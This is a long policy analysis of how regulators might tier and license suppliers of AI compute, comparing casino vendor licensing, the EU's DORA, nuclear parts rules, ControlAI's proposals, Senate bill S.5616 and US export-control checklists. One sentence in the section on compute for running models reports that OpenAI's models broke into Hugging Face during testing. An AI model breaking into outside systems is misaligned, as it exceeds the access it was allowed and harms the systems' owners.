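It is hard to tell whether any of these classes work. All five regulators can refuse or revoke, but there seem to be no published figures on how often they do so for vendors in each class, and no study of whether the firms they investigate most thoroughly cause less trouble. One of the few records of enforcement is a New Jersey case from the 1990s, *Division of Gaming Enforcement v. Bean*. A note in the New Jersey Administrative Code cites it for the principle that a licensee who knows a vendor is unlicensed deserves some financial penalty. This suggests that New Jersey took the requirement seriously, but it doesn't show whether the state had put vendors in the right classes.

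A long period without scandals would also be weak evidence that licensing works. Casinos lose money when a supplier cheats them, so they already use cameras, auditors and security staff to prevent it. Licensing may add a great deal to these precautions or very little.

### Banks and their technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, takes a different approach. A technology supplier can serve banks without asking a financial regulator's permission. The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets may later designate it as critical, which puts it under their direct oversight. Article 31 of DORA gives four criteria:

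- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and assets of the institutions it serves
- how important those institutions are to the financial system
- how far they rely on the supplier for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move the work elsewhere

None of the four is about the supplier's honesty. A supplementary EU regulation of 2024 sets numerical thresholds for some of them. Broadly, a supplier passes the first screening if the institutions that use it for important functions make up at least 10% of their category by both number and assets.

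The authorities published their first list of 19 firms in November 2025. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Equinix and Digital Realty's Interxion, which rent out space in data centres. The list overlaps considerably with the suppliers of AI compute, at least those closest to the developer in the supply chain. Nvidia and TSMC were not on it. DORA covers the digital services that financial institutions use, and a bank that depends on a cloud provider's chips has no contract with the company that manufactured them.

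A designated supplier must answer questions and accept inspections. If it refuses, the authorities can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. They can only recommend changes to how it runs its business, but national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using it. Under DORA, the authorities cannot designate suppliers that serve only their own corporate group. A similar exclusion in an AI scheme would exempt Google's data centres from any duties when Google uses them to train its own models.

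The UK has a similar regime under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The Treasury may designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the supplier's services are and how many and what kinds of firms rely on them. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators set and enforce the rules, which took effect in January 2025.

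A year later the Treasury had not designated any providers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 had already disrupted several British banks. This confirmed their dependence but does not show whether designation would have helped. The EU's list is also too recent to show whether oversight makes failures rarer or shorter.

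### Parts for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plant operators but generally not the firms that make the plants' parts. A supplier's duties depend on where its part is used. A part is safety-related if, during or after an accident the plant is designed to withstand, the plant relies on it to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down safely or limit the release of radiation. A valve in the emergency cooling system would qualify, but an identical valve in the office heating system would not.

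Anyone who makes a safety-related part needs a quality programme that meets the 18 criteria in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's rules. The criteria cover subjects such as design control, tests, records and audits. The plant's operator writes these requirements into its purchase contracts, and the supplier passes them on to its own suppliers, so they can reach a maker several steps away from the plant.

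Part 21 of the same rules also requires suppliers to report defects. A supplier that discovers a possible defect in a safety-related part generally has 60 days to work out whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If so, the supplier must notify the NRC within two days of a director or responsible officer learning of it, and send a written report within 30 days. If the supplier cannot judge the danger because it does not know how a customer uses the part, it must warn the customer within five working days. Directors and responsible officers who knowingly fail to notify the NRC may face personal fines.

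These duties do not always reach the original manufacturer. Many manufacturers do not want to run a nuclear quality programme for a few sales a year, so the rules let a plant or a specialist firm buy an ordinary commercial part and "dedicate" it. The buyer identifies the characteristics that matter for safety, checks them by testing or inspection, and takes over the duty to report defects. The manufacturer may not know that the part is in a nuclear plant.

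These rules have not kept bad parts out. In 2022 the NRC's Office of the Inspector General reported that counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect items were present in operating US plants. It could not establish how many, because the NRC did not usually require plants to track them. A duty to report defects works only once somebody has noticed one, and counterfeiters try to make their parts hard to detect.

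### The principles compared

The table below applies each sorting principle to the AI supply chain. The third column is a rough guess at which suppliers would rank highest.

| Principle | Who uses it | Who would rank highest in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function: what does the firm supply? | New Jersey and New York; Massachusetts for its primary class | Cloud operators, designers of AI chips and their software | Officials may read the same words differently |
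| Access: what can its staff reach? | Saskatchewan, for non-gaming suppliers | Cloud operators, data-centre landlords, maintenance contractors | Misses flaws built into a product before delivery |
| Money: how much does it sell? | Massachusetts, for its secondary class | Chip designers, cloud operators, builders, power companies | Misses small firms with sensitive work |
| Dependence: how many customers would its failure hurt? | DORA and the UK regime | Fabs, equipment makers, the largest cloud operators | Ignores honesty |
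| Consequence: what happens if this part fails? | US nuclear rules | Makers of whatever parts protect the model or the run | Someone must first decide which failures matter |

Function and access are closest to what the previous section called closeness to training, and dependence is closest to irreplaceability. The US Defense Department's security levels for contractors also belong mainly under access, since they vary with the sensitivity of the information a firm handles. Money is a poor measure of both closeness and irreplaceability, but it is popular because anyone can read it off an invoice. Massachusetts uses it to trigger closer scrutiny, and it may work better that way than as a test of risk.

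### What transfers to AI

New Jersey's test would need little rewriting for AI suppliers. A regulator would ask whether a product could let someone see, copy, alter or stop a training run, instead of whether it could affect the outcome of a game. The power to move a firm up a tier would also be useful, because a supplier's role can change quickly.

Massachusetts's treatment of subcontractors would be a poor model for AI. A casino buys most of its important goods and services directly, but a developer that rents its compute may have a contract only with the cloud operator. The data center's landlord, the server maker, the chip packager and the fab would all count as subcontractors and fall outside the scheme. New Jersey's approach to online gambling fits AI much better because it considers what a firm does, regardless of whom it contracts with.

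The nuclear industry's duty to report defects may suit suppliers that nobody can replace. A casino regulator can credibly threaten to revoke a vendor's licence because casinos can usually buy their linen, or even their slot machines, from another vendor. An AI regulator could not credibly threaten TSMC in the same way. A duty to warn customers of flaws does not depend on that threat, and a developer or chip designer could write it into a purchase contract, as nuclear operators do. TSMC might refuse such a term, since valve makers can decline nuclear work and a fab with more orders than capacity has at least as much bargaining power.

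In all of these regimes, the regulator can also act through the buyer, which it already regulates. In New Jersey, a casino's contract with a vendor has no force unless the vendor has the right licence, registration, exemption or waiver. EU regulators can tell a bank to drop a supplier, and a nuclear operator that buys a bad part puts its own licence at risk. A frontier developer in the United States needs no licence to train a model, so a regulator there could not yet threaten to revoke one for using an unlicensed supplier. It would have to act against the supplier directly, which is hard if the supplier is abroad, or persuade legislators to require developers to use licensed suppliers.

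## Setting the boundaries between tiers

Once a regulator has chosen a principle for sorting suppliers, it has to decide where one tier ends and the next begins. Massachusetts sets the boundaries for casino vendors by their annual sales. Proposals for AI mostly use computing capacity, but two of them set thresholds for data centres that differ by a factor of 1,000.

### Function, size, customer or country

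A regulator that assigns tiers by function puts a cloud operator in a high tier because of what the operator can do to a training run, and doesn't have to revise the tier when chips improve. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill works partly this way. According to Hogan Lovells' *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill would extend existing security rules to data centres and managed service providers (firms that run other companies' IT), and would let regulators designate further suppliers as critical. But if function were the only criterion, a start-up that rents out fifty chips would be in the same tier as Oracle.

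Sorting suppliers by size would keep start-ups out of the stricter tiers, but size is a poor guide to how much access a supplier has to the model. The landlord of a gigawatt data center and the cloud operator inside it have the same number of chips on the premises, although only the operator can easily copy the model.

Sorting by customer suits a government that worries about who gets the compute, which is why the US remote-access rule does it. It works less well for licensing suppliers, because a supplier's tier could change whenever it signed a contract. If a customer lied about who owned it, the supplier would also be in the wrong tier without knowing it.

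The country where a supplier operates matters because inspectors need the host government's help to enter a data centre abroad, and that government might force the supplier to give it access. But chips and companies can move between countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into groups. The Vanguard USA reported that BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

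The most workable approach is probably to sort suppliers into tiers by function first, then by size within each function. The regulator could take account of a supplier's customers when it sets licence conditions, and of its owners' nationality when it investigates their suitability.

### Capacity installed, sold or used

Installed capacity is hard to hide and exists before training begins, so the regulator can investigate the operator in advance. Its main fault is that it counts too many operators as frontier suppliers. An operator that rents 100 chips to each of 1,000 customers has as much installed capacity as one that rents 100,000 to a single developer, but only the second is likely to be hosting a frontier run.

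Sales are the natural measure for a chip seller. The AI Diffusion Rule used a threshold of this kind. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an exception for shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year to any one recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer could have taken the full allowance in December and again in January, acquiring about 3,400 chips in a few weeks. BIS has since removed the exception, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A regulator that revived the idea could count sales over any 12-month period and treat companies with the same owner as one buyer.

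The capacity a provider uses for one customer comes closest to measuring a training run, but often only the provider knows it, and it can change overnight. A provider could cross the threshold by moving chips from one customer to another, long after the regulator had finished its investigation. The figure would be more useful in a licensed provider's regular reports than as the test of whether it needs a licence.

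### ControlAI's compute licence

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to ban superintelligent AI, has proposed one of the few explicit licences for suppliers. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for national AI safety institutes to become independent regulators and issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need a training licence for any run above 10^25 FLOP. Firms that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the application added no significant capabilities. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order models to be shut down.

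ControlAI's three licences each cover a different activity, so there is only one tier for suppliers. An operator with slightly over 100 chips would need the same licence as one with a million. The plan leaves open whether the 100-chip threshold applies to a single building or to everything a firm owns, and it has no separate licence for chip designers, manufacturers or sellers.

ControlAI dropped the number in its later *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK. Under the bill, the home secretary would designate "regulated resource providers", giving priority to those with a significant share of the country's AI compute. The definition covers anyone who produces, supplies, distributes or controls compute in the UK, so it could include chip sellers as well as cloud operators. A designated provider would have to keep a register of whom it supplies, how much compute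 they get and, if known, what they intend to use it for. It would also send the government regular reports on its capacity and largest customers. It would not need permission to trade, so the scheme is closer to the EU's designation of critical bank suppliers than to a licence.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the bill on 8 September 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures. Sobel also proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, described in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, that would let ministers take powers to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. This would affect suppliers directly but would not sort them into tiers.

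### Senate bill S.5616

In the United States, Mitt Romney and four other senators proposed lighter duties and a much higher threshold in S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it never became law. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department that could review models trained with more than 10^26 operations and block their release if they posed unmitigated biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber risks.

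Anyone who owned a "covered data center", defined as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would have had to report its location and the owner's name. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips would have had to apply know-your-customer (KYC) standards to foreign customers. This meant recording each customer's name, internet address, place of use and ultimate owners, keeping the records, and reporting customers who might threaten national security. The office could have fined anyone who broke these rules up to $1 million a day.

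These duties did not amount to a licence, because no supplier would have needed permission to operate. The data-centre duty required only limited notification. The KYC duty had no size threshold, so a firm that rented a few ordinary servers to a Canadian shop would have had to comply. But a foreign company could have avoided the checks by renting through a subsidiary incorporated in Delaware, because the bill counted any entity organised under US law as a US person.

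No bill of 2025 or 2026 in Congress seems to contain a compute licence for suppliers. The nearest ones regulate buildings or developers:

- Senator Bernie Sanders's S.4214, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop new construction until Congress passes AI safeguards.
- A draft bill would make large data centres publish operating details, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.
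- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to shut down dangerous models, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)). The pause would cover systems trained on more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

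Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Similar bills may well return, since Democrats won both chambers in November and, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), voters seem to have given them a mandate to act on AI.

### What each line catches

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its rated peak, leaving out a shortcut that skips zeros. That puts its TPP at about 15,800. Dividing a line by the chip's rating gives the number of chips that reach it. How long those chips would take to train a model also depends on utilisation, the share of the rated peak that a real run achieves:

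time = operations in the run ÷ (rated operations per second × utilisation)

The table assumes 40% utilisation.

| Line | H100s needed to reach it | Time for a 10^25 FLOP run | Time for a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's compute licence: 10^17 FLOP/s | about 100 | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| US remote-access rule: 12 million TPP | about 760 | 13 months | 10.6 years |
| S.5616: 10^20 operations per second | about 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

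ControlAI's threshold is far below anything a frontier developer would use. Thirteen standard eight-chip servers reach it, as does a single rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. It could therefore cover a very large number of operators. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply a world total of roughly 11 to 17 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 29% held outside the five largest owners would have been enough for over 30,000 clusters of 100. The actual number of operators is certainly lower, because many own far more than 100 chips, but a regulator could not closely investigate even a few thousand firms.

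The best argument for such a low threshold is that it is hard to evade. To finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in six months without using a licensed site, a developer would have to spread it over about 160 sites of 100 chips each.

The 12 million TPP line also catches clusters that could not complete a frontier run in any useful time. BIS uses the line to limit how much compute certain foreign companies can rent, whatever they do with it, so this is less of a problem for BIS than it would be for a regulator trying to identify frontier suppliers.

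S.5616 had the opposite fault. Its threshold for data centres was too high to cover many of the sites that could train the models it regulated. A data centre with 30,000 H100s could train a model using 10^26 operations in about 97 days, but its owner would not have had to report it. The threshold was also ambiguous, because it counted "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their bit length. If eight-bit operations count, 50,000 H100s would reach it. Setting the threshold in TPP would have avoided most of this ambiguity.

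A regulator can get a better match by first choosing the size of the training run and the longest plausible training time, then calculating the capacity required. A 10^26 FLOP run completed in six months needs about 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or roughly 16,000 H100s.

### Splitting capacity and training over distance

The simplest way to stay below a threshold is to divide the hardware between sites. An owner with 60,000 H100s on each of two campuses would not have had to report either campus under S.5616, because the threshold applied only to machines in one place.

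Google trained Gemini Ultra, its most capable model of 2023, across several data centres joined by its own fast network. So when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that large-scale training needed chips in a single location, this was already not quite true for the largest companies. Training across sites is much harder over the ordinary internet. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 on machines spread over three continents, but the run used only about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of a 10^26 run. Distance is probably still an obstacle for a developer that has to rent whatever machines are available, though not for one with its own fast network between data centres.

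The remedy is to add up capacity across sites, as BIS already does in the remote-access rule. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole.

Adding up a developer's compute is harder when it rents from several unrelated providers, because each knows only what it supplies. A regulator that received returns from all of them could calculate the total. The returns in ControlAI's draft bill would list customers above a set share of a provider's capacity. A threshold based on a fixed amount of compute would work better for this purpose, because a customer renting 16,000 H100s uses only 1% of the capacity of a provider with 1.6 million.

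### Better algorithms and newer chips

Even a well-chosen compute threshold goes out of date, and two trends call for moving it in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that pace continued, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take an eighth as many in two years, and about 12,600 H100s could do it in 29 days. The threshold would have to fall to keep covering models of that ability.

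As chips get faster, a threshold fixed in operations per second covers smaller and smaller facilities. About 44 of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, are enough to reach ControlAI's threshold. The threshold would have to rise over time to avoid covering more and more ordinary businesses.

Indexing the threshold could help, but the regulator would first have to decide its purpose. A threshold meant to mark the frontier should rise with the largest training runs, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, even though the number of suppliers above it would grow quickly. ControlAI's test of national share indexes the threshold to the market, which would keep the number of designated firms small. But even a small share can be a lot of compute, since 1% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 was over 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 FLOP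 training run in about a month.

Scheduled reviews are a cruder remedy, and their interval matters because, at Epoch AI's estimated pace, the compute needed for a given result falls nearly threefold in one year and eightfold in two.

### Compute for running models

A tier boundary based on total training operations doesn't account for anything that happens after training. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored better when it used more compute on each answer, so a developer can now get more out of a model without a larger training run. Running a model can also cause harm directly. MeriTalk reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

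Hardware thresholds handle this better, because a chip has the same TPP whether it trains a model or runs one. But they also cover firms that only run chatbots or sort photographs. A licensing regulator could exempt work clearly unrelated to frontier AI, as BIS does for recommender systems.

Thresholds based on the size of a training run are a poor guide to the risk of theft. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fit in the memory of 25 H100s. An operator with four eight-chip servers could therefore hold all of the model's weights and still fall below ControlAI's threshold, the lowest of the three. A separate trigger based on whether the supplier holds the weights would fix this.

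### Who may change a line

A legislature can set a threshold in statute, which gives suppliers certainty but may leave the threshold unchanged for too long. Under S.5616, the commerce secretary would have sent Congress any recommended changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but only Congress could have adopted them. The bill had no such review for the data-centre threshold.

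An agency can act much faster. BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review, but by then suppliers will have had to comply for two months. This speed is useful against smuggling, but it would worry a firm that is partway through building a data centre and does not know which tier it will be in when the centre opens.

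ControlAI has suggested two other arrangements. In its plan for a regulator, an expert board sets the thresholds, which keeps the decision away from ministers but gives the board a lot of power over an industry. In its draft bill, the home secretary can designate a provider by giving it notice with reasons. The home secretary must review the list of designated providers every 12 months, but needs Parliament's approval to remove one. Adding providers would therefore be easier than removing them, and the list might grow longer than necessary.

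The legislature could instead set the principle (for example, that a tier covers any site able to complete a training run of a stated size within six months) and leave the regulator to update the capacity figure. Suppliers could then check the regulator's calculation, and the regulator could not lower the threshold simply to extend its authority.

### An illustrative three-tier scheme

The scheme below is an illustration that no government has adopted, and its numbers are starting points for discussion. It applies to activities, so one company may need a different permission for each of its businesses.

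| Tier | Operators of AI machines | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 250 million TPP or more (about 16,000 H100s) | None, unless the regulator moves one up |
| Limited licence | 25 million to 250 million TPP (from about 1,600 H100s); also any operator, whatever its size, that holds a frontier model's unpublished weights | Designers of AI chips; firms that sell one customer more than 25 million TPP in any 12 months; landlords of full-licence sites |
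| Registration | 2.5 million to 25 million TPP (from about 160 H100s) | Smaller sellers of AI chips; landlords of other sites above 2.5 million TPP; fabs, packagers, memory makers and equipment makers that serve AI chip production |

Operators are firms that administer the machines, including developers that run their own. Sellers include server makers and resellers. At 40% utilisation, the smallest site with a full licence could complete a 10^26 run in about six months, and the smallest in the limited tier could complete a 10^25 run in the same time. Registration would mainly help the regulator spot small sites that someone has linked together. Operators below 2.5 million TPP would be exempt unless they held a frontier model's weights.

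Operators would add up their capacity across all sites under common control and any other sites that share a training workload. Sellers would treat companies with the same ultimate owner as one customer. The regulator would recalculate the tier boundaries every year from a formula in the statute and give existing suppliers 12 months to adjust. It could also move a supplier up or down a tier, but it would have to give written reasons, and the supplier could appeal.

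A supplier's tier would determine only how thoroughly the regulator investigated it. Continuity duties would be separate, so TSMC would only have to register as a fab but could still have substantial continuity duties.

The full-licence threshold should keep the number of close investigations manageable. At the end of 2025, the world's AI compute outside the five largest owners would have filled at most 200 to 300 clusters of 16,000 H100-equivalents, and any one country would have had only some of them. Total compute has grown since, so the maximum is now higher. The threshold is also low compared with recent frontier runs. A run of Grok 4's size would take about two and a half years on the smallest site that needs a full licence. Setting the threshold this low allows for better algorithms, but it also means investigating some operators that will never host a frontier run.

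## What a supplier must prove at each tier

A licensing regulator investigates a supplier's suitability, meaning whether the firm and its owners and managers are fit to hold a licence. Six tests cover most of what a regulator would want to know: ownership and foreign control, integrity, technical competence, financial soundness, security, and independence from the developer. The regulator could copy rules from elsewhere for most of these. Independence is harder, because several of the largest suppliers own part of their customers or are developers themselves.

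US export controls produced the fullest official checklist for AI suppliers. The checklist lasted about two years, and its criteria are more useful than its track record.

### The Data Center Validated End User programme

Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to many countries. Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, a foreign data centre could qualify once and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. This made the programme closer to a licence for the firm than most export rules are. BIS created it on 2 October 2024 by extending an older programme for companies in China and India.

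According to the Federal Register (2024), an applicant had to file:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it
- its dealings with any organisation on US sanctions or export blacklists
- its physical and cyber security arrangements, and its rules on which employees could reach the machines
- a plan showing how much compute each use required
- its network design, its service providers and its plan for keeping banned vendors out of its supply chain
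- its training and procedures for complying with export controls

A committee from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed applications. It also considered whether the host country's government had promised that the chips would be used safely. An approved data centre had to accept inspections by US officials and report twice a year on its chips, its customers and what they used the compute for. BIS expected about ten applications.

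The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a much longer list of conditions and split the programme in two. It also divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan and the UK, had almost unrestricted access to chips, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries had almost none. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) points out that most countries were in between, including Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the EU.

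| | Universal authorisation | National authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Firms with headquarters in the US or an allied country | Firms from most other countries |
| What it covered | Data centres anywhere outside the restricted group | Data centres in one country |
| Limits | No more than 25% of the firm's AI compute outside the allied group, and 7% in any one country there; US firms had to keep at least half in the US | 633 million TPP per firm and country in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s), rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000) |
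| Agreement between governments | Not a condition of eligibility | Required |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set the national limits so that each firm would stay about 12 months behind the largest frontier clusters. If one firm owned the chips and another ran them, both needed authorisation. A licensing scheme should copy this dual requirement, because otherwise a licensed owner could hand its machines to an operator nobody had investigated.

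There seems to be no public record of BIS approving any data centre. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the Diffusion Rule, eight months before the main security conditions were due to apply. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre programme. Large projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates got their chips under ordinary export licences instead. We therefore can't know whether the checklist would have kept out unsuitable firms, or whether a good firm could have met it at a bearable cost.

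The older programme survived, but its history would worry an applicant. In August 2025 BIS called the programme a "loophole" and removed Chinese factories owned by Samsung and SK hynix from it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS says VEU program is loophole* (2025). BIS objected that the programme let a few foreign companies supply those factories without licences, although it was designed to do that. A supplier will spend less on proving its suitability if the government can withdraw approval for reasons unrelated to the supplier's conduct.

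A later draft tied the amount of proof to the size of the purchase. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes three levels. Buyers of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to disclose their business and accept inspections, and anyone installing 200,000 or more in one country would probably have needed assurances from that country's government. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026. Tying proof to purchase size is sensible for a licensing scheme, although size should not be the only factor that increases the proof required.

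### Ownership and foreign control

An applicant would file a chart that traces its ownership through holding companies to named people or governments. The chart should include anyone who could gain control later, such as a lender whose loan converts into shares. The regulator would check the chart against company registers, sanctions lists and the parent companies' accounts, and ask the intelligence services about owners it could not trace.

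Existing rules differ widely on how large an ownership stake must be to raise concern. Casino regulators in Massachusetts investigate owners of more than 5%. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its blacklist to companies at least 50% owned by firms already on it, then in November suspended the extension for a year, according to KPMG's *U.S. BIS suspends expansion of end-user controls* (2025). The BIS data-centre checklist was much stricter. It required data centres to report every stake or loan from a restricted country, except that a company listed on an allied stock exchange could ignore investments below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower.

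A 50% ownership test is easy to apply and suits an automatic ban, but an owner can escape it by selling down to 49%. A 1% test catches nearly everything, so it makes sense only for triggering a duty to report. The checklist left the harder question of whether a foreign owner could influence the firm to the US government's rules for defence contractors. Under those rules, a foreign parent can sometimes keep its shares if it hands its voting rights to approved US citizens.

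Foreign ownership alone should not disqualify a supplier, since much of the supply chain is foreign, but an applicant that cannot or will not identify its owners should fail. The remote-access rule applies similar logic to chip exports. If a foreign data centre refuses to share its checks on who owns its customers, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it can resolve the doubt, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

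In the illustrative scheme, a full-licence applicant would identify every owner above 5% and any stake linked to a restricted government, whatever its size. A limited-licence applicant would identify owners above 10%. A registered firm would name owners above 25%, the usual threshold in anti-money-laundering rules, and the regulator would check the names only against sanctions lists.

### Integrity of owners and managers

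Casino regulators' character tests would apply to AI suppliers almost unchanged. Directors, senior managers and owners with large stakes would disclose their employment history, criminal record, lawsuits and past dealings with regulators, and the police would check their fingerprints.

The data-centre checklist was oddly narrow here. It covered compliance with export controls, respect for human rights and links to foreign militaries, but not convictions for fraud or theft. Under its staff rules, nobody who had worked for the government or armed forces of a restricted country could have unescorted access to the data centre. People who had worked for private companies in those countries could qualify after further vetting. Gibson Dunn's January 2025 list of restricted countries included Cyprus, which has compulsory military service. Read literally, the rule could have denied a Cypriot technician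 unescorted access for having served as a conscript.

A better rule would vet people according to what they can access. An administrator who can copy model weights deserves a closer check than a finance director who never enters the building, although casino rules would usually rank them the other way round. Vetting for a full licence should therefore cover senior people and anyone with administrator rights or unescorted access to the machines. For a limited licence, the regulator could investigate directors and major owners and leave the operator to vet its own technicians, subject to spot checks. But if the operator held a frontier model's weights, the regulator would vet the people who could access them.

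A registered firm would sign a declaration that its directors had no relevant convictions. The declaration is weak evidence of honesty, but a false declaration is easier to prove than bad character and would give the regulator clear grounds to remove the firm from the register.

### Technical competence

An honest firm can still be careless. The Irregular incidents came from a set-up error that research into the company's owners would not have revealed. The data-centre checklist accepted either a track record in running large data centres securely or a credible plan for doing so. This kept the programme open to new firms, but a plan is weak evidence that the applicant can carry it out.

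The regulator should ask applicants for a full licence to demonstrate their controls. Its engineers could have an operator show on live machines that a supposedly isolated environment has no route to the internet, cut off one customer without disturbing the others, and find a dummy file that inspectors have copied without permission. Applicants would also submit in writing the qualifications of key staff, the name of their head of security and a record of every serious incident in the past three years. The regulator should be somewhat suspicious of applicants that report no incidents, because most large operators have had a few.

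What a supplier should demonstrate depends on its business. A landlord might show that the cooling survives a power failure, and a chip designer might show that it can send out a firmware fix quickly. For a limited licence, one such demonstration and a certificate from an outside body would probably be enough. Registration needs no test of competence, because a small reseller that handles its orders badly mostly harms its customers.

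### Financial soundness

The checklist mentioned a data centre's "financial viability" only once, under ownership, and gave no figures. That was a reasonable place for it, since a firm short of cash may accept money from an owner it would otherwise refuse. Such a firm may also cut security staff before it cuts anything a customer would notice.

Some AI suppliers carry unusual financial risks. CoreWeave's March 2025 share prospectus showed that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue and that CoreWeave had borrowed billions of dollars to buy chips. But insolvency does not always stop a supplier from operating. Core Scientific, which hosts computers for other firms, kept operating under bankruptcy protection from December 2022 to January 2024. A few months later it signed large hosting contracts with CoreWeave.

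The regulator should ask what would happen to the machines and the model if a supplier failed, rather than try to predict which suppliers will fail. A full-licence applicant would file three years of audited accounts (or its funding agreements, if it is new), the dates its debts fall due, a list of customers that each provide more than 10% of its revenue, and a plan naming who would run the site during insolvency. It could also hold enough cash to operate for 90 days without new income, which would give customers time to move their checkpoints and confirm that the old copies were erased.

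Limited-licence applicants would file accounts and the insolvency plan but would not need a cash reserve. A registered firm would only have to tell the regulator if it became insolvent, so that the regulator could track where its chips went.

### Physical and cyber security

The data-centre checklist was most detailed on security. It required the controls associated with FedRAMP High, plus nine more. FedRAMP High is the strictest standard the US government applies to commercial cloud services for unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. The server area could not have windows, and the site needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

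The rules for model weights were more original. An operator had to store the weights of the most advanced models on devices that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to leak the weights within six months, users could reach the weights only through a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a model of two terabytes, the threshold is about one megabit per second, which is slower than most home broadband, so the rule would have covered almost every ordinary network connection.

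Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already have FedRAMP High approval for some of their cloud services. Most of these services are for government customers, so the approval is weak evidence of how secure a new site built to train models would be.

The US Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is a useful model for suppliers that hold sensitive designs but no weights. It has three levels:

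| Level | What a contractor must meet | Who checks | Defense Department's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic requirements | The contractor, every year | About $4,000 to $6,000 a year |
| 2 | 110 requirements for protecting sensitive unclassified information | Usually an outside assessor, every three years | About $105,000 to $118,000 per three-year cycle |
| 3 | 24 more, aimed at state-backed attackers | Government assessors, every three years | $2.7 million at the start and $490,000 a year for a small firm; $21.1 million and $4.1 million for a larger one |

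The level 2 estimate covers the assessment but not the cost of meeting the requirements. The department assumed its contractors already met them, but many probably did not. It expected about 77,000 firms to need an outside assessor's certificate, and only a few hundred had one when the requirement began to enter contracts in November 2025. The original timetable made outside assessment a much more common contract condition a year later. An AI regulator that required certificates from every supplier on its first day would not have enough assessors.

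CMMC is also a poor fit for a cloud operator because it mainly protects information about defence contracts. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is more relevant. It describes five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should usually stop. Irregular's Dan Lahav co-wrote it, so a firm with security expertise can evidently still make set-up errors.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop | RAND's example of their resources |
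|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
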